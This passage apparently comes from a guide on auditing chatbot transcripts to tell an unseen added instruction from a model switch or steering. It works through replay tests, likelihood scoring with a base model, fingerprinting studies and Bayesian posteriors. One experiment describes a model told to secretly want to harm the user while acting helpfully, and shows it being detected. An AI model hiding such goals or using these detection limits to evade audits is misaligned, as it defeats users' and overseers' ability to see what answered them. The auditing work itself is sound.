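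The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.876 when both sets of replies came from the same model and 0.725 when they came from different models. A prompt can therefore still be recognised from the replies after a switch, though less reliably. When Claude wrote both sets of replies, the AUC stayed at 0.889 or higher even when another model had completely rewritten the prompt, so an auditor may not need to guess an instruction's exact wording.

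One added sentence could hide the trace of a system prompt. When Chen and colleagues put an instruction to use a formal academic tone before the prompt, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short, structured answers, but hardly changed on general knowledge questions. If Dana's operator added a line about formality, a test on short replies might wrongly suggest that the usual friendly system prompt was gone.

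Amram compares several possible instructions more directly, using a base model, which is a language model before its training as an assistant. The auditor writes a short description of the assistant under each hypothesis and puts it before the user's question. The base model then calculates how probable the reply is after each description. For hypotheses A and B, the score is

score = Σ [log P(reply | description A, question) − log P(reply | description B, question)]

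The sum runs over all the replies, and a positive score favours A.

In one experiment, a model received an instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. Its answers looked ordinary. Using 30 answers, the method distinguished this model from one without the instruction with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram showed GPT-4.1 the two possible instructions and asked which had produced the answers, the AUC was 0.48, about chance. So another chatbot asked to judge Dana's transcript could miss a real difference.

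With six possible prompts, including no prompt at all, the method chose the right one 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% by guessing. The hypotheses have to be specific, because a vague description of an assistant with a "hidden intention" also fitted the owl-loving model, whose instruction contained no secret. Amram also found that the raw scores overstate the evidence. An auditor can correct for this by running the audited model under each hypothesis to see what scores it normally gets, which again requires replays. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to a large commercial chatbot.

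### From counts to probabilities

Suppose Dana's auditor has finished the replays and chosen two features of the real eighth reply. Feature 1 is its opening hazard warning. Feature 2 is its American spelling, such as "vapor", which is unexpected because Dana and the chatbot had both used British spelling until then.

Before looking at the features, the auditor assigns a prior probability of 90% to no intervention, 5% to an added instruction and 5% to a model switch. To get the posterior probabilities, the auditor multiplies each prior by the rates of the two features under that cause, then divides each product by the sum of the three products.

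| Cause | Prior | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 4% | 5% | 0.00180 | 6% |
| Added instruction | 5% | 60% | 6% | 0.00180 | 6% |
| Model switch | 5% | 55% | 90% | 0.02475 | 87% |

The hazard warning is almost no help in telling an instruction from a switch, because it is about equally common under both. Based on the warning alone, the probabilities of the three causes would be 39%, 32% and 29%. The spelling is 15 times as common after a switch as after the instruction, so nearly all the evidence for a switch comes from the spelling, which Dana might not have noticed.

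The calculation assumes that the features are independent under each cause, which may be wrong. On the rare occasions when the usual model opens with a hazard warning, it may be imitating American safety leaflets, including their spelling. Suppose half of those replies use American spelling. Both features then appear together in 2% of the model's replies, instead of the 0.2% that multiplication gives. The probability of a switch falls to 56%, and the probability that nothing changed rises to 40%.

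The auditor can avoid this assumption by counting the replies that have both features, but it takes many replays to show that a combination is very rare. If none of 200 replies from the unaltered model has both, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would leave a 34% chance that nothing changed. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 0.2% would take around 1,500 replies with no such case.

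Omitting a cause can distort the posteriors just as much, because they always add up to 100% across the listed causes. Perhaps the operator pasted a block of American safety text into the context, and the usual model copied its style. Suppose this produces the warning 95% of the time and American spelling 80% of the time. If the auditor gives this cause a prior of 2%, taken from "no change", its posterior is 35%, and the posterior for a switch falls to 57%. The auditor's replays were accurate but tested only one kind of instruction.

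It is difficult to recognise that the true cause is missing from the list, even with a much larger study. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) built 237 configurations from 25 open-weight models by varying the system prompt, temperature and other settings. They asked each configuration for random sequences of two words and identified it by the biases in its output. With 32 sequences, they named the right configuration 77% of the time when it was in their database. When 10% of the configurations were missing from the database, they recognised only 41% of the missing ones as new, and 23% of the configurations they flagged as new really were.

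The result also depends on the priors. If the product normally announces model switches and Dana saw no notice, a 5% prior for a switch may be too high. Lowering it to 0.5% and adding the difference to "no change" reduces the probability of a switch, given the same two features, to 40%.

If the change persists, Dana can collect stronger evidence by asking ten obscure factual questions in the same chat. Suppose the usual model contradicts its stored answers 2% of the time, with or without the instruction, and the suspected second model contradicts them 40% of the time. Four mismatches in ten would then be about 8,400 times as likely if the second model were answering. This figure again assumes the answers are independent, and asking about unrelated facts could cause the product to switch back.

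### When an instruction and a switch occur together

The same trigger can cause both an unseen instruction and a model switch. If a classifier flags Dana's question, the product might call a second model and add a reminder for it. For the Claude apps, the auditor should replay the conversation on the second model with that model's own published system prompt.

A full comparison needs a fourth condition, the second model with the added instruction. The auditor can't work out its result from the other three, because the same instruction can affect two models differently.

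Suppose the fourth condition produces the hazard warning 97% of the time and American spelling 88% of the time, and the auditor thinks that half of all switches come with an added instruction. The 5% prior for a switch then splits into 2.5% with an instruction and 2.5% without. Given Dana's reply, the chance that both occurred is 57%, and the chance of a switch alone is 33%. The total chance is 90% for a switch and 62% for an added instruction. Evidence for a switch is therefore not evidence against an instruction, and the auditor should estimate the two separately.

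The best features for telling an unseen instruction from a model switch are those that only one of them affects. In this example, the spelling depends almost entirely on the model. To detect the instruction, the auditor would look for a specific behavior that neither model shows without it, such as sending the user to the shop's own safety page.

### What a replay can't reproduce

Someone who replays a conversation from a consumer app usually lacks part of the context. The app may have added memory notes, feature instructions or reminders that the user can't copy, and it may have sent the model's earlier reasoning back to the model. The system prompts that Anthropic publishes can supply only some of this missing text. Any of the rest could cause the replies in the replay to differ from those in the app.

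The model may also have changed since the original conversation, so the auditor should run the replay as soon as possible, using a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. Replaying an earlier turn can reveal that either the model was updated or context is missing, but not which. If the provider has already retired the model, the auditor can't replay the conversation, though old transcripts can serve as a rough guide to the model's habits.

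Steering can look like an injected instruction or a model switch. A vector for caution could add warnings, as an instruction would, while also changing unrelated habits or reducing accuracy, as a weaker model might. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* gives the example of an "evil" vector that might make a model invent details in a summary. Outsiders can't apply a company's steering vectors to a closed model, so they can't replay the conversation with steering applied. They can still check whether the replies share a second model's particular mistakes and habits, which a steering vector would be unlikely to reproduce.

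### What to report

The report should include the saved conversation, the date of each replay, the exact wording of the instruction tested and the list of features chosen beforehand. It should give counts, such as 2 of 50 replies, because 4% could also mean 200 of 5,000. It should also state the priors and show how the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions.

The auditor should claim only what the evidence supports. If the eighth reply has features that almost never appear when the named model answers alone, the auditor can report with some confidence that the reply is unusual for that model in that context. If the features are also rare with the added instruction but common with the second model, the auditor can report that a switch explains the reply better than that particular instruction does. To state that the provider switched models, the auditor should have a record that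 names the second model, such as a label, a log entry or confirmation from the provider. None of this shows why the provider made the change. *AgentProv* warns that even a statistically significant difference does not prove substitution or misconduct, because ordinary settings can also change behaviour.

Dana could report that the eighth reply was unusual for the named model, and that it fitted the second model better than it fitted the named model with the one instruction tested. A switch would be the most likely of the causes considered, with a probability of about 40% to 90% depending on the assumptions. She should send this to the operator with the time of the reply, and ask for the full request and the model name recorded at turn 8.
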